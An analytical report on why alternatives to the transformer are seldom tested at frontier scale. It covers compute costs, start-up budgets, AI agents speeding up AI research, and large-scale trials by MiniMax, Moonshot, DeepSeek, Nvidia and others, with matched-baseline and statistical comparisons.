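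DeepSeek is the best example of a company making substantial architectural contributions with little compute. It developed multi-head latent attention and later its sparse attention variants. It also developed DeepSeekMoE, so it accounts for the two most recent architectural innovations on Barnett's list.

Epoch AI argues that companies need compute to test their ideas. Rich companies also benefit more from innovations whose gains grow with scale, and they can pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and thinks that companies with less compute are, if anything, likely to innovate more slowly.

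These examples are weaker evidence about architectures than about AI progress in general, because scaling laws and reasoning models are not architectures. The transformer is one, but its inventors used very little compute in their experiments, so Google's wealth probably mattered more for developing the idea than for finding it. Both sides may be right about different stages, since a company can invent a design with modest compute and still lack the compute to test it at ten times the scale.

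A failed test run of 10^25 operations would tie up all of DeepSeek's chips for weeks, but the research half of OpenAI's compute for only hours. OpenAI has more to lose from a failed main run, but it can first test the design at a much smaller scale. The largest test DeepSeek can run is close in size to its main run, so it has to take more of the risk in the model it intends to release. A company that tries an unproven design in its main model may therefore be doing so because it lacks the compute to test the design separately.

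An efficient design also saves rich companies more money. If half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 went to serving customers, a design that cut serving costs by 20% would save about $1 billion a quarter. Scarcity makes savings more urgent but doesn't increase their dollar value. Engineers at a rich company may still not pursue these savings if the main model is selling well and every chip is in use.

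### How incumbents absorb a newcomer's idea

A newcomer that finds a better architecture may not keep its lead. A design that beats the transformer with little compute will probably do even better with a lot of compute, and the companies with the most compute can copy it and train a larger version. The newcomer can't expand as fast, since a data centre campus that draws one gigawatt costs about $45 billion and takes one to two years to build.

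Reasoning models are the usual precedent for fast copying. OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024, and several other companies followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. But the leaders can also copy smaller companies by studying the papers and open models they publish. A copier also needs perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader continues to make progress.

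Epoch AI thinks smaller companies gain more from training on the outputs of a stronger model. It estimates that this could cut the compute they need severalfold, though probably not by enough to close a tenfold gap. This complicates architecture research because a student model's task scores partly reflect its teacher. A new design trained on Claude's outputs can score well without the score showing that the design itself is good. To compare designs fairly, researchers would have to train the baseline on the same outputs.

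If incumbents do absorb good ideas quickly, a better architecture can spread even if its inventor's business fails. But incumbents need a reason to consider a new design. They will copy one that already beats the transformer in public, and a newcomer may never reach the scale at which its design starts to outperform. An architecture is also slower to copy than a training method, because the copier has to write new kernels and inference software.

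### Start-ups with money for other designs

Investors can pay for tests that large companies don't want to run. In January 2026, The Information reported that Jerry Tworek, a former research leader at OpenAI, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for Core Automation, a company that planned to explore alternatives to the transformer. Two older start-ups, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, had each raised about $2 billion within a year, though not specifically to replace the transformer.

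The table estimates the largest final run that such sums could pay for. It assumes a company spends 35 cents on staff for every dollar of compute, as MiniMax and Z.ai roughly did, and puts 10% to 20% of its compute budget into the final run. It also assumes an H800 costs $2 an hour and ignores revenue.

| Money raised | Left for compute | Final run | Size of final run in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
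| $500 million | $370 million | $37–74 million | 1.6–3.3 × 10^25 |
| $1 billion | $740 million | $74–148 million | 3.3–6.6 × 10^25 |
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $148–296 million | 0.7–1.3 × 10^26 |

Half a billion dollars is enough for a serious test, since it would pay for six complete scaling ladders up to 10^25 operations, each with a new design and a baseline. A company that also wanted a commercial model would have to choose between more ladders and a larger final run. Investors usually expect a product, so a matched transformer baseline, which brings in no revenue, is easy to cut.

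Pathway, another start-up, has taken a cheaper approach. In 2025 it published a design called the Dragon Hatchling, inspired by networks of neurons in the brain, and reported that it matched GPT-2-style transformers at sizes from 10 million to one billion parameters. Training a model at the top of that range can cost a few hundred dollars. The result is a good reason to test the design at larger sizes, where its ranking against transformers could still change.

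Unconventional AI, founded by former Databricks AI head Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 to build a more energy-efficient kind of computer for AI. If it succeeds, model architectures that are slow on Nvidia's chips might run fast on its hardware. However, customers will want any new chip to run the transformers they already have, which would make it harder to sell a chip suited mainly to other architectures.

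### When AI agents supply the ideas

AI systems now do much of the work that comes before a test. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that researchers' effective output had more than doubled. This result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

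Faster coding gives researchers more ideas to test, but the tests still need chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and better algorithms, including architectures. If both used to contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn need research labour and compute for experiments. If those two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't change, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace of algorithmic improvement. After allowing for uncertainty and for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

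METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted these estimates. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

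In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that growth in compute for experiments, as distinct from training compute, explains a large part of the result. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. Each chip used for experiments then becomes more valuable, because there are more good experiments to run on it. If the price of chips and the value of progress stay constant, the company should keep adding chips until compute has also grown K-fold. Progress then rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives AI a share of about 44%.

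The reply depends on Anthropic being able to buy more compute at a constant price, which it probably couldn't, given the premium it paid for short-term compute. If the price of an extra chip-hour doubled each time the amount doubled, compute would grow only as K^0.35 under the same formula, and AI's share would be about 62%. In Tadepalli's account, AI also caused the extra spending, so one could credit AI with that part of the progress too. Either way, the faster progress needed more experiments as well as faster researchers.

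nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, offers a different explanation in a reply to METR's findings. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same technique arriving a year later. If so, even an incumbent with a great deal of compute can take a long time to get the full benefit of a competitor's idea.

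Outsiders can't tell whether a shortage of chips already delays the testing of ideas at Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would answer the question.

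If agents multiply the number of proposals by ten while experiment compute triples, the average proposal gets 30% of the compute it used to get. The company can reject more ideas without a trial or make the trials smaller. Smaller trials would strengthen the bias against designs that only win at scale. But agents could reduce other biases, for example by tuning a new design as carefully as the transformer has been tuned, or by writing its kernels. If agents wrote the $1 million kernel from the earlier example for $100,000, it would pay for itself after a tenth as many operations, so a much smaller project could justify writing it.

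Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives figures on AI's part in research, the oversight of agents, and how agents share the company's compute. To measure AI's part in research, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, and Claude models rated how much of each kind of work AI did. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and AI at least collaborated on more than 90%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). AI did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

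EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and safety work about 6%. If half of the third-quarter compute bill went to research, 12% of that half comes to about $46 million a week, enough for a weekly matched pair of runs at 10^25 operations. Neither percentage shows how much compute went to architectures.

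Anthropic discusses limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents as one way to slow AI development. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it focuses on compute because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs. Tadepalli also thinks the evidence favours rules that restrict R&D compute. Such a limit would mostly affect larger tests. In the invented example, first trials of all 200 ideas use about 7% as much compute as one run of 10^25 operations, so agents could keep proposing and screening designs while the company had less compute to test which ones work at scale.

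## What happened to alternative architectures tried at large scale

Since 2024, several companies have put alternatives to full attention into models far larger than a university could train. MiniMax left the most detailed record. In January 2025 it built a 456-billion-parameter model that used mostly linear attention. It went back to full attention that October, then adopted sparse attention in June 2026.

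### A hybrid that passed its tests

Lightning attention, MiniMax's form of linear attention, processes text in blocks to make fuller use of the chips, as FlashLinearAttention does. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes tests on models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens. Models with only lightning attention matched full attention on most tasks but were poor at finding a planted sentence in a long text. MiniMax fixed this by using full attention in every eighth layer. With one billion parameters, this hybrid scored 95.7 on the planted-sentence test, while hybrids with sliding windows instead of lightning attention scored 25.7 to 53.9.

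MiniMax also fitted scaling laws to the small runs. The fitted loss was 3.7087 × C^(−0.0798) for full attention and 3.4797 × C^(−0.0763) for the hybrid, where C is training compute in the company's units. The hybrid has the lower loss at first, but full attention improves slightly faster as compute grows. At the compute for which the full-attention fit recommends a model of seven billion parameters, the predicted losses are 2.46 for full attention and 2.35 for the hybrid. Compute would have to grow about 500,000-fold from there for full attention to catch up, so the fit gave MiniMax no reason to worry that the hybrid would fall behind.

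That margin was fragile. If the exponents had differed by 0.01 instead of 0.0035, with the losses at C = 1 unchanged, the curves would have crossed after a 3.5-fold increase in compute. MiniMax used one learning rate for every model size because it was short of compute, and Porian and colleagues' experiments show that such a shortcut can easily change the slope of a fitted line.

The largest matched test used mixture-of-experts models with 28 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active for each token. MiniMax trained a full-attention version and a hybrid on a trillion tokens each. Each run takes about 3 × 10^22 operations and costs about $68,000 at $2 per H800-hour. The hybrid did better on six of eight benchmarks.

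MiniMax then trained the full model, MiniMax-Text-01, on a cluster of 1,500 to 2,500 H800s. It has 45.9 billion active parameters, nine times as many as the models in the matched test. MiniMax released the weights and reported scores comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard benchmarks. It did not publish a full-attention model of the same size, so the scores don't show whether the hybrid design made the model worse.

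The first serious trouble came after pretraining. MiniMax trained the hybrid on another 7.5 trillion tokens, about 2 × 10^24 operations, and then used reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the rewards did not grow at first. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts and another trains on them. Both should give each token the same probability, but with the hybrid the probabilities differed. MiniMax traced the error to very large values at the output layer and fixed it by using 32-bit arithmetic there, which raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from above 0.9 to above 0.99. The company had not seen this problem in its smaller full-attention models.

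The repaired model, M1, came close to the newest version of DeepSeek's R1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, scoring 56.0 against 57.6, but it was well behind R1 in competition mathematics. MiniMax calculated that M1 needed about a quarter as many operations as R1 to write 100,000 tokens.

### Why M2 went back to full attention

MiniMax's next model, M2, uses full attention in all 62 layers. It has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active, and MiniMax trained it on 29.2 trillion tokens, using about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining, explained the choice of full attention on the company's website.

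MiniMax used full attention for M2 mainly because of quality. According to Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the day, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts from different places. MiniMax designed substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun doubted that those tests would still predict real performance at an even larger scale, or that they had found every weakness.

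Developers also needed more compute to tell a real difference in quality from chance as tasks got harder. If two models each attempt 500 pass-or-fail tasks once, pass about half, and succeed or fail independently of each other, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Detecting a true three-point gap at two standard errors would take about 2,200 tasks per model, and in agentic work each task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Sun adds that the data mix changes constantly, so an experiment from last month might give the opposite result today.

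Linear attention is also much more sensitive than full attention to low-precision arithmetic, which companies use to serve models cheaply. Sun thought MiniMax could have spotted M1's precision problem earlier.

The serving software was immature too. Companies rely on prefix caching, which stores the processed form of text that many requests share, such as an earlier conversation. They also use speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model predicts several tokens and the full model checks them together. Both are simple with full attention because each token's keys and values are stored separately, so the software can drop the last few. Linear attention merges them into one summary, so the software has to keep copies of earlier summaries to go back. In theory, linear attention starts to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but Sun thought nobody would get near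 that point in practice without solving these problems.

MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2. It took a partly trained full-attention model, restricted some of its attention to nearby tokens, and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. A trillion tokens at M2's size take about 6 × 10^22 operations and cost about $130,000, so MiniMax could afford to try many versions. It varied the share of full attention, mixed full and sliding-window attention within and between layers, and adjusted how the model encodes word order, but none of the versions was good enough.

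*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the scores. The table shows a selection.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Word extraction, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Word extraction, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Finding several planted items, 128K tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation from Kalamang, using a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
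| SWE-bench Verified, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer-service agent, retail, after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer-service agent, telecom, after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The fine-tuned scores are mixed, although VentureBeat called the results definitive. According to *No Free Lunch*, an account of MiniMax's findings by LMSYS, the group behind the serving software SGLang, every sliding-window version did extremely poorly on agent tasks. But in the published table, the hybrid lost five of seven agent tests and won two. The gap on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, is only about 1.4 standard errors if MiniMax ran each task once. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka also reads the comparison as more nuanced than a simple win for full attention. The losses at 128K tokens are much larger, and they matter more for an agent that has to work through a large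 body of code.

The hybrid in the table uses sliding windows and began as a full-attention model, whereas MiniMax-Text-01 used lightning attention from the start, so these scores don't measure the design that MiniMax had abandoned. MiniMax published no comparable scores for the lightning hybrid's deficits in multi-hop reasoning, so outsiders have only the company's description of them.

### The reply from supporters of efficient attention

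Many people online took Sun's post as proof that efficient attention had failed. Within days, Torsten Scholak, whose team was building hybrid models, replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) that Sun had said only that efficient attention still had some way to go before it could beat full attention in industrial systems. The LMSYS account also calls the return to full attention a pragmatic choice rather than a rejection of efficient attention.

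Scholak accepted that MiniMax had made the right decision for a model of M2's size at that time, but thought M2's design would make full attention harder to sustain. M2 keeps its reasoning from earlier turns, and its performance drops if users delete that reasoning. A long session therefore accumulates tens of thousands of extra tokens, and the model has to attend to all of them.

Scholak's best technical argument was about where to put the full-attention layers. Sun had found that the sliding-window models lost attention patterns that the original had developed early in pretraining, and that MiniMax could not identify by hand every part of the model that needed full attention. For Jet-Nemotron, Nvidia trained a network that could switch between layer types at each layer, then used an automated search to find the best arrangement. A 36-layer model with 3 full-attention layers, 7 sliding-window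 layers and 26 linear layers has about 30.5 billion possible arrangements.

The evidence for Jet-Nemotron comes from small models. Its four-billion-parameter version beat Qwen3-1.7B, a transformer with less than half as many parameters, and generated text up to 21 times faster. The comparison provides little evidence about quality at equal size. Scholak noted that M2 was 57 times as large as the biggest Jet-Nemotron and that nobody had published an architecture search like Jet-Nemotron's at M2's scale.

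### Sparse attention in M3

MiniMax returned to efficient attention with M3 in June 2026, this time using sparse attention. The company lists the model at about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, with inputs of up to a million tokens.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra set of queries and keys, called the index branch, scores every earlier token, and each block gets the score of its highest-scoring token. Each group of attention heads then picks its own 16 blocks, always including the one containing the current token, and performs ordinary attention on those 2,048 tokens.

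The index branch can't learn from the ordinary training signal, because picking the top 16 blocks is an all-or-nothing choice that provides no gradient. Lai and colleagues instead train the branch to imitate the weights that the main attention assigns to the selected tokens, and they block this imitation signal from changing the rest of the model. The model uses full attention for the first 40 billion tokens while the index branch learns, so that the branch doesn't start by choosing blocks at random.

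A formula in the paper gives the reduction in operations. For an input of N tokens, full attention takes 2 × 64 × 128 × N² operations with the paper's 64 query heads of dimension 128. The sparse version takes 4 × 128 × N² for the index branch, assuming it also has dimension 128, plus 4 × 64 × 128 × N × 2,048 for the main attention. Full attention therefore takes 1.9 times as many operations as the sparse version at 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many at 131,072 and 28.4 times as many at about a million, the last of which matches the paper's figure. The index branch still compares every token with all earlier ones, so its operations grow with the square of the input length. At a million tokens it accounts for almost 90% of the sparse version's operations, and the reduction can never exceed 32-fold with these settings.

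Measured speedups were smaller. On H800s at a million tokens, the sparse model processed its input 14.2 times faster and generated text 7.6 times faster. MiniMax reported that M3 itself processed input more than 9 times faster and produced text more than 15 times faster than the previous generation.

MiniMax ran a better matched test of sparse attention than it had of lightning attention. It trained two models, each with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on three trillion tokens. One used full attention and the other sparse attention. Training each model took about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, or about $240,000 of compute. Their losses were nearly indistinguishable throughout training. The sparse model did better on 25 of the 34 reported evaluations and worse on nine, most of them by small margins.

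A third model began as the full-attention one, switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens, and trained for another 400 billion. It also stayed close to the baseline on most tests. After further training on long texts, it scored 72.12 on a set of long-input tasks at 128K tokens, against 72.00 for full attention. M2's sliding-window conversion, by contrast, lost 18 points on one such task. A likely reason is that a sliding window excludes distant tokens by position, while the index branch can still reach any earlier block that seems relevant.

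The quality tests stop at 128K tokens, though, while the main selling point is a million. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval and list reinforcement learning as a next step for the method. M1's precision problem appeared during reinforcement learning. MiniMax didn't publish a full-attention version of M3, so the matched comparisons come from models with about a quarter of its active parameters.

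The serving software is now ready sooner. vLLM, an open-source serving engine, supported M3, including prefix caching and speculative decoding, on the day the model was released. Sun had named both features as unsolved problems for linear attention eight months earlier. Both are easier to support for sparse attention because it keeps a separate key and value for every token.

### Mamba and its hybrids

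Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the state-space model Mamba in December 2023. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters and took about 5 × 10^21 operations to train, or about $11,000 of compute on H800s. They compared it mainly with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, and reported that Mamba performed about as well as transformers twice its size.

The ICLR 2024 conference rejected the Mamba paper. Reviewers wanted results on established benchmarks for long inputs and more evidence from task performance rather than loss on text. Another conference accepted it later that year, after the Israeli company AI21 Labs had released the first large Mamba hybrid in March 2024.

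AI21's Jamba had 52 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. A later version had 398 billion parameters, 94 billion of them active. AI21 found that the hybrid did better than pure attention or pure Mamba in models of 1.3 billion parameters, but it published no full-attention version of the large models.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi ran the largest well-documented trial of Mamba without attention. Its Falcon Mamba model, released in 2024, had seven billion parameters and was trained on almost six trillion tokens, which took about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. The institute's 2025 Falcon-H1 models combined Mamba with attention.

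Nvidia has gone furthest with this kind of model. Its Nemotron-H models of 2025 had up to 56 billion parameters and used Mamba layers for most of the network. Nvidia trained an eight-billion-parameter transformer on the same data as its eight-billion-parameter hybrid, but did not do the same at 56 billion. It kept the mixture of Mamba and attention in the Nemotron 3 family, which reached 120 billion parameters in 2026. Nvidia has an unusual reason to pay for such trials, because it sells chips and wants customers to have models that run well on them.

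Tencent also used Mamba in its reasoning model Hunyuan-T1 in 2025. Nearly all competitive reasoning models used traditional attention at the time, and MiniMax named Hunyuan-T1 as the one exception. Tencent didn't release the weights and disclosed few details, so other developers can learn from the trial only that a large company thought the design was worth using.

### Kimi Linear and Kimi K3

Moonshot published a new form of linear attention days after Sun's post. The method is meant to reduce the interference that builds up when a model adds every key and value to the same fixed-size summary.

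*22,580*, a technical history of the Kimi models by Baseten, a company that serves AI models, explains how a design called DeltaNet differs from simple linear attention. Simple linear attention updates its summary of the text by adding the product of each new key and value. It never removes anything, so a long text eventually overloads the summary. DeltaNet looks up what the summary already holds for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. If the lookup returns v_old and the write strength is β, a later lookup with the same key returns (1 − β) × v_old + β × v_new. At β = 1, the new value replaces the old one.

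DeltaNet can replace a specific item in its summary of the text, but it can't clear many at once, for example when the text changes subject. Mamba-2 can do this by shrinking the whole summary at each step, but it then forgets everything at the same rate. Gated DeltaNet combines the two methods. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, learns a separate rate of forgetting for each channel of the summary, so it can keep some information for a long time and discard the rest.

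*Kimi Linear* describes a hybrid model with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. The model had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Moonshot reported that it beat full attention under fair comparisons. Moonshot trained full-attention models and a Gated DeltaNet hybrid as baselines, gave them the same fine-tuning, and found that Kimi Linear matched or beat both on mathematics and coding tests.

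The hybrid's pretraining gain was equivalent to using 1.16 times as much compute, which lowers the excess loss by only about 1.5% with an excess-loss exponent of 0.10. Scholak incorrectly describes this as a loss "1.16x better" at the same compute. The memory and speed benefits were larger. The hybrid stored 75% less data for past tokens and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

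Scholak welcomed the Kimi Linear result but warned that M2 had roughly five times as many parameters. MiniMax's earlier test gives more reason for caution, because a hybrid also beat full attention in its models with 5 billion active parameters before problems appeared in the larger model. Kimi Linear has 3 billion active parameters.

Moonshot nevertheless built its flagship model on the design. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and Kimi (2026) names Kimi Delta Attention as one of its two main architectural updates. According to Baseten, the language model has 23 groups of four layers, and three layers in each group use Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that at its launch in July 2026, K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and first among open models. K3 is good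 evidence that a linear-attention hybrid can compete near the frontier, which makes the broadest reading of Sun's post hard to defend.

Moonshot's new flagship is weaker evidence that the hybrid is better than full attention. Moonshot reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than its previous flagship, which *Kimi K2* (2025) describes as a model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gain combines the effects of new attention, new connections between layers, a new mixture-of-experts design, and better data and recipes. If the Kimi Linear gain of 1.16 times carried over unchanged and the gains multiplied, the other changes would account for a factor of about 2.2.

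Alibaba took a similar route with Qwen3-Next in September 2025. The model had 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and used Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. Alibaba compared the model with its own older transformers, which had different recipes. Qwen3.5 followed in February 2026, with the same mix of layers and 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active.

### DeepSeek's sparse attention

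DeepSeek adopted sparse attention by publishing a small trial and converting a large model. The trial compared Native Sparse Attention, its block-based design of early 2025, with full attention in a model with 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 270 billion tokens. Training it takes about 5 × 10^21 operations, or about $11,000 of compute.

In September 2025, DeepSeek put a different design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, into a model with 671 billion parameters. According to Lai and colleagues, a small indexer scores earlier tokens one at a time and all attention heads share the same selection, whereas in MiniMax's design, separate groups of heads choose blocks of tokens. Selecting individual tokens is more precise, but chips can read blocks faster.

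DeepSeek made V3.2-Exp, a sparse-attention model, by continuing to train V3.1-Terminus, which uses full attention. It kept the training setups as similar as it could so that users could compare the two. V3.2-Exp scored about the same overall, and DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half. This is one of the few public comparisons at this size. It shows that a trained model can switch to sparse attention, but it doesn't show that a model learns as well with sparse attention from the start, because V3.1-Terminus had already learned most of what it knew with full attention.

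The approach has since spread. Lai and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, the company's 2026 flagship, among models that make ordinary attention sparse. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, cites at least eight other sparse-attention designs.

### Diffusion language models

Trials of diffusion language models have mostly aimed at speed. A diffusion model has an advantage over a left-to-right one if it can write equally good text in fewer passes than there are tokens.

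In May 2025, Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that generated almost 1,500 tokens a second. It roughly tied with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small left-to-right model, on several coding tests, but scored 40.4 to Flash-Lite's 56.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Google didn't publish the sizes of the two models or how much compute it used to train them.

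Inception, a start-up founded by Stanford researcher Stefano Ermon, sells diffusion models called Mercury. In 2025 it reported speeds of more than 1,000 tokens a second on H100s, and in February 2026 it released a reasoning model, Mercury 2. Inception raised $50 million in late 2025, which would pay for a final training run of about 1.6 to 3.3 × 10^24 operations under the assumptions used earlier for start-up budgets. The company has not published its models' sizes either.

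The LLaDA group, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, has been more open. Its first large model had eight billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, and the reported 130,000 H800-hours would have cost about $260,000. The group found that the model performed similarly to Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size on many tests. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of different text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of architecture, data and compute.

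Ant Group's LLaDA2.0 reached 100 billion parameters at the end of 2025, of which about 6 billion are active. Ant Group converted it from an existing left-to-right model, as DeepSeek had done for its sparse-attention model. This saved most of the cost of pretraining but left open whether a diffusion model of that size would learn as efficiently from scratch. A comparison with a matched full-attention model would also be harder to interpret here than in the other trials, because diffusion can worsen the pretraining loss without harming the finished product, as Kaplan noted.

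### How many trials had a full-attention twin

The table lists the largest or best-documented trials and the closest published comparison with a conventional model.

| Trial | Total / active parameters | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01, lightning hybrid | 456 billion / 45.9 billion | Matched pair at 28 billion / 5 billion |
| M2 with sliding windows | About 230 billion / 10 billion | Same size, converted from full attention |
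| M3, sparse attention | 428 billion / 23 billion | Matched pair at 109 billion / 6 billion |
| Jamba, Mamba hybrid | 398 billion / 94 billion | Matched models at 1.3 billion |
| Nemotron-H, Mamba hybrid | 56 billion, all active | Matched pair at 8 billion |
| Qwen3-Next, linear hybrid | 80 billion / 3 billion | Older Qwen transformers |
| Kimi Linear, linear hybrid | 48 billion / 3 billion | Same size, trained from scratch |
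| Kimi K3, linear hybrid | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Kimi K2, with many other changes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, sparse attention | 671 billion / 37 billion | Same size, converted from full attention |
| LLaDA, diffusion | 8 billion, all active | Llama 3, with different data |
| LLaDA2.0, diffusion | 100 billion / 6 billion | Left-to-right models from Ant Group |

Three of the 11 trials had a full-attention counterpart of the same size with closely matched training. In two of those, M2 with sliding windows and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the new design inherited most of its training from the counterpart. Only Moonshot, with Kimi Linear, trained both designs from scratch at the full size of the trial. Kimi Linear tied with Qwen3-Next for the fewest active parameters among the attention hybrids.

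The matched pairs are also small compared with the models they were meant to justify. Each model in M3's pair used about 10^23 operations, a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a frontier run. Based on Cunningham's estimate of Kimi K3's training compute, an otherwise identical model with full attention would have cost around $54 million to train on H800s, and Moonshot would have had no use for it as a product.

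Nearly all the designs tried at large scale keep some full attention or reuse its components. Sparse attention is the easiest to try because a developer can convert a finished transformer. In M3's experiment, the conversion took 400 billion more tokens, 13% of the three trillion needed to train a model from scratch. Sliding windows are also simple, and OpenAI used them in its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. This surprised Sun, because MiniMax's own attempt had failed. Linear attention and Mamba have reached hundreds of billions of parameters only in hybrids with full-attention layers.

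There is no well-documented public trial of a pure state-space model trained from scratch with more than seven billion parameters. There is also none of recursive reasoning models or Pathway's Dragon Hatchling at the scale of the models in the table. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their leading models or the results of failed experiments, so large companies may have tested some of these designs privately.

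## What independent replications have found

In nearly all the trials above, the company that built a design also chose its baseline, training recipe and tests. Independent groups have less stake in the result, but few can afford to retrain models as large as MiniMax's or Moonshot's. Their replications have therefore mostly used models of a few million to a few billion parameters, and most of the designs they retested gave no lasting gain.

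### How matched retraining works

The baseline is usually a small transformer similar to Meta's Llama models. Researchers change one component, such as the function that turns attention scores into weights, and train both versions with the same code, text, tokenizer, optimizer and number of steps. If the change adds parameters or arithmetic, they shrink another part of the model to compensate. They then score both models on the same text and tasks.

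Researchers measure the noise floor by training the baseline several times with different random seeds and calculating the standard deviation of the scores. The changed model's z-score is its gain divided by that standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, a gain of 0.3 points has a z-score of 1.5, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

Testing many designs at once makes false alarms more likely. If a group tests 19 changes that all do nothing and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, the probability that at least one change appears to matter is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 19 tests, this lowers the threshold to 0.26% and raises the required z-score from about 2 to about 3. The stricter threshold also rejects some real improvements.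 A change with a true gain of 2.5 standard deviations passes a z-score threshold of 2 in about 69% of single runs, but a threshold of 3 in 31%.

### Google's test of more than 40 changes

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), a Google study that set the pattern for later replications, tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer. The baseline had 223 million parameters. The researchers pretrained each variant on Google's own chips for 524,288 steps and repeated the first eighth of that training five times to measure the noise between runs. They then fine-tuned each variant on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and separately trained it to translate English into German.

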